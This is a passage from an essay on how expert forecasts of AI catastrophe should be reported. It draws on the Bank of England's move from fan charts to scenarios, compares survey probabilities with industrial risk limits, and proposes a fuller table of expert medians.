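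In its response, the Bank of England (2024) promised to act on all 12 of the review's recommendations. It agreed that fan charts had not worked well with the public but left open whether scenarios could replace them. The charts may have been more accurate than their reputation suggests. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) found that they were fairly well calibrated for inflation and less so for growth. Statistical estimates of the percentiles did better in some respects, especially in the tails.

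In November 2025 the Bank of England added a section on risks and scenarios to its quarterly report, as Reuters' *Bank of England to explain rates decisions in more detail from November* (2025) had reported it would. The following April, when war in the Middle East made energy prices hard to predict, the Bank's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) set out three scenarios and no central forecast. This went further than Bernanke had advised, since he wanted the Bank to keep publishing a central forecast.

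Taylor (2026), a member of the committee, notes in the speech *Central reservations* that the scenarios give no probability distribution, but the uncertainty remains: "even if one takes out the fan chart, the fan is still there". Staff had set energy prices in scenario C, the worst of the three, at roughly the 95th percentile implied by options markets. But scenario C also assumes an unusually strong response from wages and other prices, so the chance of both together is at most about 5% and may be much lower. Like the 95th-percentile carbon cost that the US government used to publish, the scenario gives no information about worse outcomes.

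Taylor passes on a warning from Charles Goodhart, a former committee member, that people shown an odd number of scenarios may mistake the middle one for the forecast. He suggests giving the public some idea of how likely each scenario is.

The central forecast returned within three months, in the July *Monetary Policy Report* (2026). That report also includes a milder and a more adverse scenario, and warns that the three don't reflect the full distribution of risks. By November the outlook was worse, and that month's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) opens with a single path on which inflation reaches about 5% by the middle of 2027. In April's mildest scenario, which Taylor had placed near the middle of the distribution, inflation peaked at a little over 3.5%, according to Reuters (2026).

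The Bank of England has also begun to publish regular reviews of its forecast errors, starting with its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026). This part of Bernanke's advice would probably be the hardest to copy for AI catastrophes, because there are no past forecasts of them to check.

### Disagreement described in words

The International AI Safety Report, whose second edition appeared in February 2026, is the most official account of AI risk. The UK's AI Security Institute published it with the support of more than 30 countries, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*. It resembles the IPCC's storylines more than an exceedance table. It explains how people might lose control of AI systems and reports that experts disagree widely about how likely this is, without pooling their views into a headline probability. It also treats a slowdown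 in AI progress, steady progress and a sharp acceleration as all plausible up to 2030.

Saying that experts "disagree widely" avoids presenting a median as a consensus, and governments with very different views of AI can all sign a report that says it. But the phrase would be accurate whether one in twenty experts expected a catastrophe or half of them did, and a policymaker might reasonably respond differently in those two cases. The report could stay cautious and still describe how many experts hold each view, for instance by citing the share of researchers in published surveys who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more.

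### Is 10% in five years intolerable?

On the summary page for its Delphi study, MIT says that under most established risk-governance frameworks, a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" and would trigger mandatory precautions. MIT doesn't name any of these frameworks, but several industries have numerical limits or targets for risk. A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year, or 1 in 48.

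| Hazard | Limit or target | How many times higher 1 in 48 a year is |
|---|---|---|
| Accident killing 50 or more people at a British industrial site | 1 in 5,000 a year | about 100 |
| Failure of a large US federal dam | 1 in 10,000 a year | about 200 |
| Damage to the core of a US nuclear reactor | 1 in 10,000 a year | about 200 |
| Any one type of catastrophic failure in an airliner | 1 in a billion flight hours | about 7,000, for an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year |

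Only the British figure is explicitly a line between tolerable and intolerable risk. The others are design standards or guidelines for when to act. The distinction hardly matters here because all four figures are so far below 1 in 48. MIT's catastrophes can also be vastly larger than an accident that kills 50.

However, these standards apply to one site, dam, reactor or type of failure, whereas the experts were estimating harm from AI across the whole world. Regulators can enforce a strict limit on every plant and still accept a sizeable total risk. If each of the world's 400 or so nuclear reactors had a 1-in-10,000 chance of core damage every year, the chance of at least one such accident within five years would be about 18%. Most of those accidents would not be catastrophes by MIT's definition, but Fukushima, which cost well over $100 billion, would have been.

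Governments also live with some risks above MIT's line because they can't ban them. The UK's register gives a catastrophic pandemic a 5–25% chance in five years, and officials respond with stockpiles and plans. AI is more like a nuclear reactor, which a regulator can refuse to license, because companies choose to build it. That is a good reason to apply the stricter standard to AI.

The comparison is fairer with an event defined only by deaths. LEAP's median of 0.3% by 2030 covers about four and a half years, which is roughly 1 in 1,500 a year. That is more than three times the British limit for an accident that kills 50 people, and LEAP's event kills over 800 million. Even the median for slow AI progress, about 1 in 5,600 a year, is just under the limit for 50 deaths. MIT's conclusion therefore doesn't depend on its experts' high estimates or its broad definition of catastrophe, but it does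 require treating survey answers like an engineering analysis. A nuclear regulator would not license a plant based on a survey, whatever the answers.

### Rewriting "2% by 2050"

The sentence "experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% by 2050" leaves out what counts as a catastrophe, who the experts were and what they assumed about AI progress. A fuller version for a policymaker might read:

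In May and June 2026, experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel estimated the chance that AI directly causes a global disaster that kills, within a five-year period, more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period.

| Catastrophe by | Median if AI progress is slow | Median overall | Median if AI progress is rapid | Mean overall | Experts giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
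| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% | not available | not available |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% | not available | not available |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% | not available | not available |

"Slow" means that AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and "rapid" means that it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Nobody can check these probabilities against experience, because no such catastrophe has happened.

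The last two columns are empty because the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey gives only medians. These still limit what the share of experts who gave 10% or more could be. The overall median for 2050 is 2%, so that share could be anything from zero to almost half. For 2100 with rapid progress, the median is 10%, so the share is at least half.

Another line could compare AI with all other causes of a catastrophe this size. The median expert attributed 67% of the total risk of such a catastrophe to AI if AI progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. This comparison would help readers put small probabilities in context.

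The experiments on readers support two parts of the rewrite, using numbers instead of phrases and including longer horizons. They also suggest that verbal warnings about uncertainty reduce trust somewhat, so the sentence about checking may make readers trust the table less. That sentence still belongs there because it is true and the reader's decision may depend on it.

The arithmetic of pooling forecasts shows that a median can hide a worried minority and that an overall figure can hide a dangerous scenario. The rest of the case for these reporting methods is judgment, because nobody has tested whether a minister who sees the scenarios, the mean and the share of worried experts understands the risk better or just remembers the largest number.

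A headline could turn the largest number, 10%, into "experts see a 10% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity", which drops both the date and the assumption of rapid progress. Someone who wanted to dismiss the risk could instead quote the 0.08%, which is 125 times lower. Putting the overall median between the two scenarios should help a little, if Goodhart is right that people look to the middle. Writing the condition into every cell would help more but make the table harder to read.

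A grid of nine medians also looks like the output of a model, but the medians summarize opinions, which people tend to round. Bernanke's complaint about false precision applies even more strongly to the grid than to the fan charts, which started from a record of real errors. Writing "about 1 in 1,000" instead of 0.08% would better show how rough the figure is.

The table's biggest problem may be its length, since journalists rarely reproduced the fan charts either. A briefing should therefore include a sentence that makes sense without the table: "The median expert sees a 2% chance that by 2050 AI will cause a disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, or 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid." This is about three times as long as the original and still leaves out how many experts are much more worried than the median. The institute could add that number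 from the survey answers it already has.
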